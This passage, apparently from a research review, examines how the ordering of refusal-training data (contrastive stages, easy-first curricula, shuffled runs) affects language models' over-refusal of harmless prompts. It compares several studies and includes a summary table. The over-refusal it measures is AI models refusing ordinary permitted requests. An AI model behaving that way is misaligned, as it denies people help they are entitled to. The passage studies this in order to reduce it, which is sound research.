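Using the harmless prompts in a contrastive stage thus helped about 10 points more than adding them to refusal training, with little or no loss of safety. Unlike Gupta and colleagues' training sets, the contrastive stage seems to have improved the models' ability to tell harmful from harmless prompts. However, scores on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell by one or two points, and an automated judge preferred the two larger models' answers over those of models with refusal training alone only 46% of the time. The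 smallest model answered 83% of OR-Bench prompts in the main results but 93% in a later table for what seems to be the same setup. The average above uses the lower figure.

The contrastive stage reduced $K$ between harmful and harmless XSTest prompts, although its training data included all the harmless ones. The paper also tries to prove that the stage must reduce $K$, but one step is invalid. That step uses the inner product of two gradients as an upper bound on the product of their norms, but the inner product can never be larger than that product. The measured reduction is therefore better evidence than the theorem.

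The safety tests do not separately measure how models respond to harmful requests written without alarming words. Nobody knows whether the contrastive stage would help a model refuse the question about the relative and her house, or whether it mainly teaches the model that alarming words can be harmless.

### What else changed besides the sequence

Comparing the last two columns comes closest to testing the effect of order, since both runs use the same 250 harmless prompts and only one uses them before refusal training. But the runs also differ in at least four other ways.

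The contrastive stage uses a loss that compares prompts with each other, whereas refusal training teaches the model to imitate answers. The contrastive stage also draws on 500 additional harmful prompts and updates all the weights in the early layers, while refusal training uses LoRA. Harmless look-alikes make up about half of each contrastive batch, but only one or two of the 128 examples in a typical refusal-training batch.

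Lu and colleagues varied one of these factors, the number of additional harmful prompts. With 250 instead of 500, the smallest model answered about 84% of the harmless prompts on the same four benchmarks. That is less than with all 500 but more than the 78% without a contrastive stage, so the extra prompts explain only part of the benefit.

The researchers could have isolated the effect of order by running the contrastive stage after refusal training, or by applying its loss throughout. There is good reason to expect the original order to do best, because $K$ affects how refusals spread while the model is learning them. Reducing $K$ afterwards would not by itself undo refusals that had already spread. If so, order would matter, but in a different way from the worry about easy-first training. Learning the relevant distinction early would help, whether or not the examples are hard.

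A toy experiment also suggests that learning tasks separately before refusal training can limit over-refusal. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained small two-layer transformers to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string, depending on the examples they saw. Some networks trained on both tasks equally throughout, while others started with one task making up 90% of their training and moved gradually to an even split. The researchers then taught each network to refuse one task and keep doing the other.

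The networks that had learned the tasks one after the other rarely refused the wrong task, while those that had learned them together often did, especially early in refusal training. To find out why, Bruijns and colleagues disabled the second attention layer. In networks trained on both tasks equally, performance on both fell to around 50%. In the others, it fell to 2% on one task but stayed at 99% on the other, so the two tasks relied on different parts of the network.

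The experiment varied the order of pretraining, not of refusal examples, and the gradual schedule also changed the total mix to about 70% of one task. The comparison of refusals covers only the 22 out of 100 evenly trained networks that had learned both tasks well. Still, the experiment raises the possibility that an easy-first curriculum makes a keyword rule easier to remove by keeping it separate from what the model later learns about intent. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) points in a similar direction for language models, reporting fewer refusals of harmless requests when safety measures start earlier in pretraining.

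### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have compared easy-first, hard-first and shuffled orderings of the same refusal-training prompts by measuring both over-refusal and harmful answers to reworded requests. Comparing the three orders is not unusual. *Ladders of Thought* (2026), for example, used all three to train models on reasoning problems, where easy-first did better than random order and hard-first did worst. The table shows how close existing refusal studies come to making this comparison.

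| Study | Orders compared | Same examples in each order? | What determines the order | Over-refusal measured? | Reworded or disguised harm measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Easy-first, shuffled | Yes | How safely the model already responds | Yes | Not for the run that changes only order |
| Gupta and colleagues | Hard-first, shuffled | Not at the reported checkpoint | How often the model gives harmful answers | Yes | Yes |
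| Lu and colleagues | Contrast first, contrast mixed in | No | Kind of training | Yes | Not separately |
| Son and colleagues | Both orders of two datasets, shuffled | Yes | Kind of question | Yes | No |
| Zbib and colleagues | Harmless first, harmful first, alternating, random | Uncertain | Harmful or harmless | Yes | Only in other dialects and spellings |

Kumar and colleagues' Sequential run is still the best test of difficulty order. An earlier version of their paper, based on single runs, does report its over-refusal rates, which were 0%, 0% and 1.2% on the three models, the same as for shuffled DPO. This is some evidence against entrenchment, though the earlier doubts about near-zero rates and which prompts counted as easy apply here too. In those single runs, easy-first order also lowered the harmful response rate by an average of 8.0 points, nearly twice the reduction in the later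 version.

Zbib and colleagues tried the most orders, with five models and three proportions of harmless to harmful examples. Averaged over these 15 setups, the models refused 22.3% to 24.2% of harmless prompts and 91.6% to 92.4% of harmful prompts, depending on which of the four orders was used. They report this as a null result, but their training software reshuffled the data by default, so the models may never have seen the examples in the intended order.

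Individual setups varied much more than these averages. With 80% harmless examples, ALLaM refused between 12.2% and 23.2% of harmless prompts, depending on the order of the file. When the researchers repeated five selected setups with new random seeds, the standard deviation of this rate was below 0.6 percentage points. Some of the intended order may therefore have remained after the reshuffling, or the files may have contained different examples. In a single pair of DPO runs, Llama-3-8B refused 29.5% of harmless prompts with the harmless-first file and 74.8% with the harmful-first one. Zbib and colleagues treat that gap as a sign that the setup is fragile, not as an effect of order.
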